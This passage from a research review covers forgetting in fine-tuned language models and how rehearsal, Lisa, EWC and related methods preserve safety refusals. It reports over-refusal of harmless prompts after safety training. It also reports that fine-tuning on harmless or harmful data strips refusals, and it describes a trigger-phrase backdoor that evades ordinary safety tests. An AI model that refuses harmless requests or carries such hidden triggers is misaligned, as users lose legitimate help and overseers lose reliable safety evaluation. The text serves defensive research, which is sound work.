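| COVID-19 answers | 46.0 | 90.0 | 89.8 |
| Explanations | 37.2 | 73.5 | 73.0 |

On average, the 11-billion-weight model kept 99.8% of its best performance and a 3-billion-weight version kept 98.0%. Reversing the order of the tasks gave similar results with the smaller model. The larger model could also combine instructions it had learned separately. When the prompt for a tweet in someone's style also required a given word, the model included the word 46.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% without that requirement.

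Scialom and colleagues rehearsed 1% of each old dataset, which they counted as 1,000 examples out of 100,000. If they did this for all 50 datasets, the model saw about 50,000 old examples alongside up to 100,000 new ones, so about a third of its training material was old. Even the 0.25% runs would have contained about 11% old material. The study shows that a small sample of each old dataset can be enough, but it doesn't show that old data can make up only 1% of the training mixture.

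They also tried LAMOL, starting from the smaller T0. Its score on the held-out datasets fell from 48.2 before training to 33.6, while rehearsal with real examples scored 46.6. They attributed this to LAMOL being better suited to classification and similar tasks than to open-ended writing. LAMOL was probably also at a disadvantage because T0 had never been trained to generate examples of its original 50 datasets.

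### Pretraining as the reason

Such good retention was surprising because small buffers had often fallen far short of joint training in experiments on image classifiers. Scialom and colleagues considered T0's size, instruction tuning and pretraining as possible explanations. They ran the same sequence of tasks with three other models to distinguish between them.

T5 with 3 billion weights had the pretraining but not T0's instruction tuning, and it retained the new tasks about as well as T0. The much smaller T5-small learned less but also kept most of what it learned. Its score for putting the required word in a headline fell from 67.8 just after learning to 64.8 at the end, and its score on COVID-19 questions fell from 54.1 to 49.5. The third model, which had 3 billion randomly initialized weights and no pretraining, never learned the tasks properly and scored 0.1 on the headline test even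 at its best. Scialom and colleagues concluded that the ability to learn continually comes from pretraining.

The two T5 models are good evidence that neither great size nor instruction tuning is necessary. The evidence that pretraining matters is weaker, because the model without it hardly learned to write headlines and so had almost nothing to forget. A better test would be to train a model to master the tasks without broad pretraining and then check whether it retains them. However, Scialom and colleagues cite other studies, some outside language, that found less forgetting after pretraining. McRae and Hetherington found the same in small networks in 1993.

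A plausible explanation is that pretraining already gives a model much of what a new task requires, such as grammar, vocabulary and the ability to pick out the main point of a text. Learning to write haiku would then take a fairly small change to the weights, and a few examples of each old task may be enough to keep that change from affecting everything else. The buffer only has to preserve the connection between an instruction and the skill it calls for, rather than teach the skill again.

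This argument depends on the buffer covering the behaviour one wants to keep. Performance on T0's held-out tasks survived without rehearsal of those tasks, but they resembled the classification and question-answering tasks in the buffer. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering made up only about 18% of their customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0's data, and people preferred InstructGPT's answers to the resulting model's 79% of the time.

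### What TRACE measured

In *TRACE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested chat models that could handle more varied requests than T0: the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat and Vicuna, and the 7-billion-parameter Baichuan 2. They trained each model on eight tasks in sequence, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks covered opinions in Chinese social media posts, the US central bank's policy stance, summaries of council meetings, Python code, school science, two kinds of arithmetic, and simplified German news.

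Besides accuracy on these tasks, TRACE measures how far training has changed the model's other behaviour. If R₀,ᵢ is the original model's score on test i and Rₜ,ᵢ its score after t tasks, the change over M tests is

ΔRₜ = (1/M) Σ (Rₜ,ᵢ − R₀,ᵢ)

Wang and colleagues calculate this separately for general ability, instruction following and safety. For instruction following, they had GPT-4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's on prompts such as requests for emails or programming help, and used the win rate to approximate the change.

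The replay runs rehearsed 10% of the data from earlier tasks, together with examples from LIMA, a small public collection of instructions and good answers. The results for the larger Llama-2-Chat were:

| Test | Original | Plain fine-tuning | LoRA | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on the eight new tasks | – | 49.9 | 28.0 | 56.6 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 43.1 | 2.1 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning (BBH) | 49.7 | 19.5 | 39.0 | 36.5 |
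| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 54.6 | 41.9 | 50.6 | 47.7 |
| Questions in many languages (TyDiQA) | 27.7 | 32.3 | 26.9 | 32.5 |

Replay solved the classical problem of forgetting earlier tasks while learning later ones. All five models ended with slightly positive backward transfer on the new tasks, compared with losses of 6 to 15 points under plain fine-tuning of all the weights. Replay recovered part of the loss in reasoning and factual knowledge but almost none of the loss in mathematics.

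Replay did little for instruction following either. After plain fine-tuning, the model's answers won 12% of comparisons with the original model's and lost 58%. With replay, they won 15% and lost 55%. LoRA preserved more of the general abilities than replay did but did worst on instruction following. On a separate set of 178 prompts about hateful speech, most comparisons ended in ties, which was a more reassuring safety result than those of later studies.

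Some of the forgetting on the new tasks was shallow. The smaller Llama-2-Chat classified 65.8% of the central bank texts correctly after the fourth task, none after the fifth (school science), and 59.5% after the sixth (arithmetic), although it had not trained on those texts in between. Guessing among a few labels would score well above zero, so the model had probably started to answer in the wrong format. According to *SAE-FD* (2026), TRACE counts an answer on this task as correct only if it matches the label exactly. With replay, accuracy on this task stayed between 73% and 81% throughout.

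The loss of mathematical ability probably had a related cause. GSM8K problems require several steps, but the answers in TRACE's arithmetic tasks give only the final number, so replaying them gives the model more practice at leaving out the steps. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by having GPT-4 add explanations to the answers for all eight tasks. Models trained on these longer answers scored about 13 points higher on GSM8K than those trained with replay. They also won 20% of the instruction-following comparisons. However, they had trained on only 500 examples per task instead of 5,000, so some of the improvement may have come from training less.

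Much of the apparent conflict between TRACE and the T0 study comes from what their replay buffers contained. Scialom and colleagues had samples from all the datasets used to train T0 to follow instructions. Wang and colleagues did not have the original alignment data for their chat models, so they used LIMA instead. By the last task, their buffer also held 3,500 examples from earlier tasks, most of which called for a label, a number or a line of code.

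### The same findings in 2025 and 2026

Later work suggests that alignment training now causes less loss of general knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compared models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families before and after instruction tuning and found low to moderate forgetting of earlier knowledge. Some scores improved, probably because instruction tuning made it easier to draw out what the models already knew. This finding is about the problem InstructGPT's mix addressed, and it does not show how well instruction following survives further training.

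The newer evidence on that question mostly supports replay, but it comes from small models. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) trained a model with 2 billion weights to turn plain-language requests into goals for managing a computing platform. Replay kept measured forgetting at or below 0.07, and the final results came within 0.05 of joint training. Like the T0 study, it used stored examples of the tasks to be preserved.

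*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. A penalty for changing the original model's probabilities almost eliminated forgetting when it applied to text resembling the pretraining data, including text the model had generated itself. A similar penalty had failed to prevent forgetting in InstructGPT, where it applied only to answers to customers' prompts. The difference suggests that the choice of inputs matters at least as much as the penalty's strength.

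Developers now also rehearse instruction following in practice. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture that includes some of the base model's original post-training data and new answers sampled from the base model on chat prompts. The sampled answers serve the same purpose as LIMA did in TRACE, but they come from the model whose behaviour the developers want to keep.

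*Replay on Demand* (2026), a study of continued pretraining, offers a newer alternative to InstructGPT's fixed replay weight. It sets the share of old data according to how far the loss on that data has risen above the original model's. This reduced forgetting considerably compared with training without replay. The method can detect forgetting only if it raises the loss on the available replay data, so it could miss the kind of decline that occurred in TRACE if the buffer had no worked mathematics problems.

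## Fine-tuning weakens safety and refusals are rehearsed, from 2023

In 2023, researchers found that aligned models stopped refusing many harmful requests after further training, even when the new data contained nothing harmful. This was more dangerous than the loss of instruction following in TRACE. As one remedy, the researchers tried rehearsing refusals alongside the new data.

### Less refusal after harmless training

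Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested two aligned chat models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Meta had released the Llama model for anyone to download, while OpenAI kept GPT-3.5 Turbo on its own computers and fine-tuned it for customers on request.

The harmless data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of instructions with helpful answers, and from LLaVA-Instruct, which has instructions about images. The researchers trained the models for one pass through each dataset, using the officially recommended learning rate and batch size for Llama. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and the ASR below counts only answers rated 5.

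| Model and new data | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The same model's rates before training differ between datasets because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation.

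Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently, across both models and all the harmless datasets. The researchers suggested that the original safety data might have covered these areas less well. If so, a buffer drawn at random from that data would have the same gaps.

Training on harmful data weakened safety more. After training on a small number of harmful examples, both models complied with most of the requests they had previously refused, including requests unlike those in the examples.

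### What the safety examples restored

Qi, Zeng and colleagues then repeated some of the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs with safety examples mixed in, each pairing a harmful instruction with a safe answer. With Alpaca as the new data, the results were:

| Safety examples added to Alpaca | ASR |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31.8% |
| 250 | 21.8% |
| 500 | 19.7% |
| 1,000 | 22.1% |

At best, the safety examples reversed a little under half of the increase from 5.5%, and adding more than 250 made little difference. They worked better against openly harmful data, reversing about three quarters of the increase when the mixture had as many safety examples as harmful ones.

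The proportion of safety examples probably explains part of this contrast. Alpaca has about 50,000 examples, so 1,000 safety examples would make up about 2% of the full mixture, compared with half in the other experiment. But that doesn't explain why going from 250 to 1,000 had no effect. The researchers pointed out that OpenAI had aligned the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, while their safety examples provided only instruction tuning, so they didn't expect a full recovery.

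Their examples also differed from those in classical rehearsal because they came from a dataset that Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) describe in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, not from the data OpenAI had used for alignment.

### How many refusals a model needs to see

Bianchi and colleagues built the dataset from 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers. They turned the questions into instructions and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write safe responses, most of them refusals. They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 from Alpaca and fine-tuned three pretrained models, two sizes of LLaMA and one of Falcon, with LoRA.

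Without safety examples, the smaller LLaMA gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness started to fall with 100 safety examples and was much lower with 500 to 1,000. The model's general abilities hardly changed. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, was 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

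The main drawback was over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues also tested 50 harmless prompts with alarming words or sensitive subjects, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half with exaggerated caution. They suspected that the training data had too few harmless prompts of this kind. If "shoot" appears only in training requests that the model should refuse, the model may learn to respond to the word rather than the request.

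The phrasing of the examples mattered too. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). This is the classical rehearsal problem in which a model learns the examples in the buffer better than the behaviour they represent. Careful selection can reduce the number of examples needed. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, 150 refusals chosen across many types of harm gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 20.4%, compared with 27.4% for 150 chosen at random.

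The LLaMA and Falcon models had no prior safety training, so they had no refusals to forget. The study shows how easily a model can learn to refuse, which is encouraging for rehearsal, but it doesn't test whether rehearsal preserves existing alignment.

### Lisa: alternating between safety data and customer data

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, considered a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and can't easily tell which examples are harmful. They first tried a form of rehearsal that alternates between blocks of training steps on safety data and on the customer's data, instead of mixing the two.

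When 10% of the examples in the customer's data were harmful, splitting the training steps equally between that data and the safety data lowered the harmful score from 51.6% to 46.0%. A company would prefer to use less computation on safety, but when only a tenth of the steps used safety data, about half of this benefit disappeared. Huang and colleagues attributed the loss to drift, in which a long block of training on one dataset moves the weights far towards values that suit only that dataset.

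Lisa, short for lazy safety alignment, adds a penalty for moving away from where the previous block ended. If f is the loss on the safety data and h the loss on the customer's data, the procedure is:

1. Starting from the current weights, wₜ, train on the safety data to lower f(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − wₜ‖².
2. Starting from the resulting weights, w̃, train on the customer's data to lower h(w) + (ρ/2)‖w − w̃‖².
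3. Repeat both steps.

The double bars stand for the distance between two settings of the weights, and ρ sets the strength of the penalty.

The one-weight model from the first section shows what the penalty does when the two datasets conflict. Its old loss is ½(w − 1)² and its new loss is ½(w + 1)². Suppose each block continues until its loss stops falling. Without a penalty, the weight jumps between 1 and −1 and finishes at −1, where plain fine-tuning also ends. With the penalty, the jumps shrink until the weight alternates between 1/(1 + 2ρ) and −1/(1 + 2ρ). For ρ = 1, it finishes at −⅓, where the old loss is about 0.89 instead of 2. For ρ = 10, it finishes at about −0.05, close to 0, the compromise that rehearsal reaches when both losses count equally.

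In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues aligned the pretrained Llama-2-7B themselves. The customer's task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Lisa trained the model for 100 steps on safety data for every 900 steps on customer data.

| Method | Harmful score: clean data | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | Task accuracy: 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.6% | 51.6% | 53.6% | 95.0% |
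| Alternating without the penalty | 34.3% | 49.0% | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| Mixing in safety data | 33.8% | 43.9% | 49.3% | 95.2% |
| Lisa | 34.9% | 40.2% | 43.6% | 94.8% |
| Penalty without safety data | 31.4% | 32.3% | 34.1% | 87.3% |

Lisa did better than ordinary mixing when the data contained harmful examples, and it added only about 8% to the training time of plain fine-tuning. Most of the protection came from the penalty. Alternation alone did worse than mixing. The penalty without any safety data gave the lowest harmful scores but made the model noticeably less accurate on the customer's task. Adding safety data recovered that accuracy but made the model somewhat less safe. The trade-off was less favourable in school mathematics, where Lisa reduced the harmful score from 52.3% to 36.8% but accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%.

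Lisa had no advantage with clean data, because plain fine-tuning on film reviews did almost no damage. A model trained only on the safety data also scored about 34%. That starting point is high, so the model is a poor substitute for a released chat model that refuses nearly all plain harmful requests. The experiment is therefore evidence about protecting a weakly aligned model from poisoned data, but much weaker evidence about the losses that Qi, Zeng and colleagues found after harmless training.

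### Is it forgetting?

Qi, Zeng and colleagues suggested catastrophic forgetting as one possible cause of those losses. Another was a tension between helpfulness and safety, since training a model to follow instructions may also teach it to follow harmful ones.

The evidence for forgetting is substantial. Safety declined after training on data that contained no harmful requests, and examples like those from the earlier training restored some of it. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, also found that the attack success rate (ASR) tended to rise as the fine-tuned weights moved further from the original ones. When they added random noise to the weights of an aligned model, its refusals disappeared while its other answers remained fairly useful. Random noise isn't optimized for helpfulness, so refusals must be fragile enough that changes to the weights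 can damage them without any conflict between the tasks.

But fragility alone doesn't explain the loss of safety, which also depends on the content of the new data. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three datasets. The attack success rate was 16.0% after Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca, but at most 0.2% after either of two subsets of ORCA, one of which was as large as Alpaca. All three datasets teach a model to follow instructions, so neither forgetting nor a general tension between safety and helpfulness easily explains the difference. ORCA resembled a set of safety examples slightly more than the others did, but Kim and colleagues thought the similarity was too low to account for the result.

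Classical theory allows for some such differences, because Evron and colleagues' bound on forgetting depends on how similar the tasks are. However, nobody has a measure of similarity that would have predicted the results for Dolly, Alpaca and ORCA.

The rival accounts below are mostly more specific claims about where and why refusals are fragile. They can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about replay.

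### Safety in the first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that alignment mainly changes how an answer begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of the harmful instructions in their test. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6%. When the researchers made it start with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure fell to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so alignment only had to teach it to start one.

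They suggested that ordinary alignment training gives a model little reason to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People don't write example answers that begin to help with a crime and then break off. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one.

If safety depends on the opening, protecting the opening should protect safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by changing how much each token of the customer's answers could affect the weights. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

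2σ(βₜ[log π₀ − log π])

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original model and the current one give that token, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The multiplier is 1 when training begins and shrinks as the token becomes more likely than it was in the original model. If a token has become ten times as likely, the multiplier is about 0.02 for βₜ = 2 and 0.89 for βₜ = 0.1. The researchers set βₜ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The opening could therefore change little, while the rest of the answer could change almost freely.

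Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 1.5%. After training on three harmless tasks, the results were:

| New task | ASR: plain | ASR: protected opening | Task score: plain | Task score: protected opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

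The method also preserved most refusals when the new data were harmful. It uses no safety examples, so replay is not the only way to preserve refusals. This doesn't show that every loss happens at the opening. The second model, Gemma-1.1-7B, also lost very little safety on the harmless tasks, so the method had almost no loss to prevent there.

On this account, rehearsal works mainly by keeping the first words of a refusal likely, so short refusals should protect a model about as well as long ones. Rehearsing ordinary refusals would then restore the same shallow protection as before. A buffer could instead include harmful answers that turn into refusals partway through. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples of this kind, along with ordinary instructions and the original model's answers to them. The model lost less safety when later fine-tuned on harmless data, but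 fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo its alignment.

Shallow refusals also result partly from how developers train models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard form of preference training with a staged version. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer.

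### A pull back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offered a more general explanation. They compared a language model to two springs joined end to end, one for the pretraining data and one for the alignment data. A larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring, which stretches less under the same force. A small amount of new training should therefore disturb the fit to each dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If a model has a thousand times as much pretraining data as alignment data, its fit to the alignment data should worsen about a thousand times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

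Their theorem supports this for an idealised model that trains on the pretraining, alignment and new data together. Fine-tuning uses only the new data, so nothing in the loss holds the model to its pretraining or alignment data. The theorem therefore may not predict what happens when a model trains on the datasets in sequence.

Ji and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples were safer at first, but their safety fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was steeper for larger models and for models with more pretraining. The decline then slowed, as one would expect if the models were approaching their pretrained behaviour.

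However, unsafe examples push a model towards unsafe answers whether or not it also tends to revert to its pretrained behaviour. Separating the two explanations would require training the aligned models on harmless data and checking whether their answers came to resemble the pretrained model's. With both mathematics and ORCA, the models kept nearly all their refusals, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to revert.

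If Ji and colleagues are right, extra alignment before a model's release gives little lasting protection, and developers need to include safety data in each later round of training. Adding more safety data should also keep helping, because in their analogy it makes the weak spring stiffer. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo runs with Alpaca, however, the ASR was about the same with 1,000 safety examples as with 250, though a single series of runs isn't enough to settle the question.

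### Refusals that are still there

A fine-tuned model may still be able to refuse but do so less often. The pretrained Llama declined harmful requests once it had the right opening, which shows that a model can have this ability without normally using it. Alignment may similarly have made harmful answers unlikely without removing the knowledge behind them, which would explain why a little training can bring them back.

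In one experiment, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture of refusals and harmful answers, adding a particular phrase to the requests that received harmful answers. The resulting model refused nearly all harmful requests without the phrase but answered most of those with it. Rehearsal had preserved the refusals in ordinary use, so a normal safety test would have missed the problem.

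If fine-tuning suppresses refusals without erasing them, a few replayed examples should be enough to bring them back, because the model only has to relearn when to refuse. If it erases them, replay has to teach refusal from the start. Hetherington and Seidenberg's old test could distinguish these possibilities by giving the same safety examples to a model that has lost its alignment and to one that never had any, then comparing how fast they learn. The figures from Bianchi and colleagues and from Qi, Zeng and colleagues can't replace this test because they come from different models and different measures of harm.

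### Training that is too aggressive

Kim and colleagues blamed much of the loss of safety on how people fine-tune. They varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches that contribute to each update. They also allowed more passes through the data so that gentler training could still learn the task. With the best settings, the ASR of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on Dolly fell from 16.0% to 4.6%, and its score for useful answers rose from 4.46 to 4.89 out of 10. On Alpaca, the ASR fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but usefulness dropped slightly.

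Ordinary rehearsal with safety examples did about as well, with an ASR of 4.8% on Dolly and 9.8% on Alpaca. Much of the apparent benefit of rehearsal may therefore disappear when the competing method's settings are well chosen. These rates come from a check that counts an answer as safe if it contains a typical refusal phrase, so a careful reader might find different rates.

Better settings were not enough for every model. With them, the ASR on the same kind of prompts after training on Dolly fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, and from 49.0% to 18.3% for a Phi model of about the same size. Llama also became less willing to help with difficult but harmless prompts, answering 74.8% of them instead of 80.5%. Even careful researchers can end up with "poor" settings, since Qi, Zeng and colleagues had followed the official recommendations for Llama.

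Kim and colleagues went further by keeping a running average of the weights during training and using it as the final model. This gave an ASR of 2.7% on Dolly and 3.1% on Alpaca without any safety examples. They attributed the benefit partly to the original weights that remain in the average. In their best setting, though, their formula keeps only a quarter of the previous average at each step, so after ten steps the original weights directly contribute less than a millionth of the average. If averaging works as well as they report, smoother training more likely explains the benefit.

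This account is consistent with forgetting. In the two-weight model, the damage that A-GEM failed to repair depended on the size of the first step. Gentle training does less damage, and rehearsal can then repair some of it.

### Who can include the safety data

Rehearsal helps only if whoever runs the later training includes it. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo for its customers, who could choose only their data and the number of passes over it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues therefore proposed in 2023 that companies that run the fine-tuning themselves add safety data to every customer's dataset. For models that anyone can download, they suggested that training software could add safety data by default, but users who object can remove it.

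A company that offers fine-tuning has good reasons to accept the proposal, because it has the original alignment data and, as Huang and colleagues note, is liable for what the models produce. But it must pay for the extra training on every fine-tuning job, and customers get a worse product if the model starts refusing their ordinary requests.

Screening the customer's data takes less compute, but it misses some harmful examples and does nothing about harmless datasets that weaken refusals. Combining screening with Lisa works better. When half of the customer's data were harmful, plain fine-tuning gave a harmful score of 46.2%. Huang and colleagues reduced this to 41.2% with a filter that missed about 8% of harmful examples, and to 33.7% with both the filter and Lisa.

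Some developers who build on other people's models already rehearse the original alignment data, as in the training mixture for Jupiter-N, but they can do this only if the original developer shares the data. Otherwise they have to use substitutes, as Wang and colleagues did with LIMA for Llama-2-Chat.

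## Classical methods compared on safety, 2025 to 2026

Rehearsing refusals reduced the damage from fine-tuning, but most experiments up to 2024 simply trained on the answers in the safety examples. Continual learning offers other options, such as matching stored logits, using stored examples to check each update, or penalising changes to the network without storing any examples. In December 2025, Alssum and colleagues compared these options on language models. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, October 2026) separated the effect of training on stored answers from the effect of matching stored logits.

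Both studies found that replay protects refusals, but their results for DER differed. DER was the best method overall in the first study, but in the second, one model trained with it answered almost half of the harmful test requests.

### Safety training as the first task

Alssum and colleagues started with pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B that had not yet been trained to act as assistants. For the first task, safety, they trained each model on 10,000 examples from the public WildJailbreak dataset. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful.

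The second task was to learn the customer's data, which was 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film reviews to classify, or 10,000 Python programming problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA for three passes over the data. Methods that needed a buffer could store safety examples equal to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 each for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for code. These came from the same WildJailbreak examples that had just been used to teach the model to refuse.

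DER and A-GEM worked much as they had with images. DER trained the model to match the logits the safety-trained model gave on the stored examples, and A-GEM projected away the part of each update that conflicted with those examples. Two of the other methods, EWC and Learning without Forgetting (LwF), needed no stored examples during fine-tuning.

### How EWC and LwF try to preserve safety

EWC estimates how important each weight is for the old task, then makes it costly to change the important ones. If wᵢ* is a weight's value after safety training and Fᵢ its importance, EWC minimises

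new loss + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Each weight's importance comes from the Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in that weight would alter the probabilities the model gives to the safety data.

The two-weight model shows the weakness of this approach. The old task's example, the input (1, 1), depends equally on both weights, so we give each an importance of 1. The penalty then pulls the weights towards their old values of (2, 0). With λ = 1, training ends at (1, 0), where the old and new losses are both ½. A larger λ lowers the old task's loss but raises the new one's, and a smaller λ does the reverse. No value of λ leads to (0, 2), where both losses are zero, because EWC penalises changes to each weight separately and can't account for a rise in the second weight making up for a fall in the first.

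LwF penalises changes in what the network computes instead of changes in its weights. The original method preserves the old network's outputs on the new task's inputs. Alssum and colleagues instead used the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which a language model computes its logits. With h(x) for the current hidden state and h*(x) for the safety-trained model's, the method minimises

new loss + β · E‖h(x) − h*(x)‖²

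where the average is over the customer's inputs. If those are all mathematics problems, LwF can preserve refusals only if staying close to the old model on mathematics also keeps it close on harmful requests.

### Results with clean data

These are the results for Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the score on the customer's task.

| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
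| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% / 24.8 | 6.2% / 95.4 | 46.4% / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0 | 0.7% / 94.4 | 0.5% / 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6 | 1.6% / 95.4 | 0.4% / 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% / 22.0 | 0.2% / 87.3 | 0.0% / 20.1 |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4 | 2.1% / 94.5 | 4.3% / 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0% / 22.8 | 2.2% / 90.4 | 9.3% / 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8 | 1.6% / 92.2 | 8.7% / 8.5 |

Refresh Learning adds a brief unlearning step before each rehearsal update, which should stop the network from memorising its buffer. MagMax merges the weight changes from safety training and from the customer's task after both are complete, keeping the larger change for each weight.

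The three methods that used stored safety examples had the lowest ASR on every task, apart from a tie between A-GEM and EWC on film reviews. A-GEM's success is surprising because it had prevented almost no forgetting when image classifiers had to choose among all ten classes. It probably worked here because learning mathematics does not require a model to answer harmful requests. If old and new behaviour can coexist, blocking the updates that would damage the old behaviour may be enough.

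On mathematics, DER lost 2.8 percentage points of performance and A-GEM lost 2.2, although Alssum and colleagues state that both methods lost less than 2 points on the customers' tasks. The test had 500 problems, so DER solved 14 fewer than plain fine-tuning did. Part of that difference could be chance, but the results do not establish that the protection came with almost no loss of performance.

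The 66.0% ASR after plain fine-tuning is far higher than the 3.3% that Qi, Panda and colleagues measured after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics. Their test prompts and training settings were different, but a gap this large suggests that one round of training on 10,000 examples produces much more fragile refusals than Meta's alignment did. The experiment shows that replay can preserve fragile refusals, but the 66.0% figure probably overstates how much a customer's mathematics data would harm a released chat model.

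### EWC in other experiments

EWC's penalty was too weak when the model was fine-tuned on mathematics, and the model still answered 44.8% of harmful requests afterwards. The penalty was too strong when the model was fine-tuned on code. The model then answered a smaller share of harmful requests, but judging by its final score, it learned less than half as much of the task as it did with plain fine-tuning.

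Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, also found that EWC gave uneven protection. They fine-tuned three instruction-following models on four tasks in sequence, tested them after each task, and averaged the ASR. EWC reduced the average from 36.7% to 17.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 14.1% for Qwen3-4B. On another set of harmful prompts, Llama's ASR was slightly higher with EWC (31.0%) than without it (27.8%).

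In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then code, and measured safety with a score that combined refusals, truthfulness and lack of bias. The score fell from 91.4 to 43.6 with plain fine-tuning and to 52.1 with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), so EWC prevented less than a fifth of the loss.

LwF has less independent support. Bach and colleagues tested a related method that penalizes changes from the aligned model's output probabilities. With this penalty, the average ASR fell by about 3 points for Qwen2.5, barely changed for Llama, and rose slightly for Qwen3. Alssum and colleagues reported a much larger reduction for LwF after mathematics, from 66.0% to 2.7%. The methods were not identical, and the strength of a penalty matters, but distillation without stored safety examples does not seem reliable.

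### Results with poisoned data

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of the customer's examples with harmful requests paired with compliant answers. They kept DER, A-GEM and LwF for this test and compared them with methods designed for safety. These included ordinary rehearsal as Bianchi and colleagues had used it, which mixes safety examples into the new data, and Lisa, which alternates between safety data and customer data.

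The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model refused after training on poisoned mathematics data, averaged over three sets of prompts. The researchers did not measure this share for every method.

| Method | ASR: mathematics | ASR: film reviews | ASR: code | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary rehearsal | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% | – |
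| Lisa | 1.8% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 18.0% |
| DER | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% | 14.4% |
| A-GEM | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% | – |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 3.0% |

A-GEM lost its advantage when the new data directly contradicted the old behaviour. After training on mathematics, its ASR was 16.6%, compared with 0.9% when the data were clean. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between the two objectives. They also state that the projection keeps the loss on the stored examples from ever exceeding its original value, but the earlier two-weight model is a counterexample.

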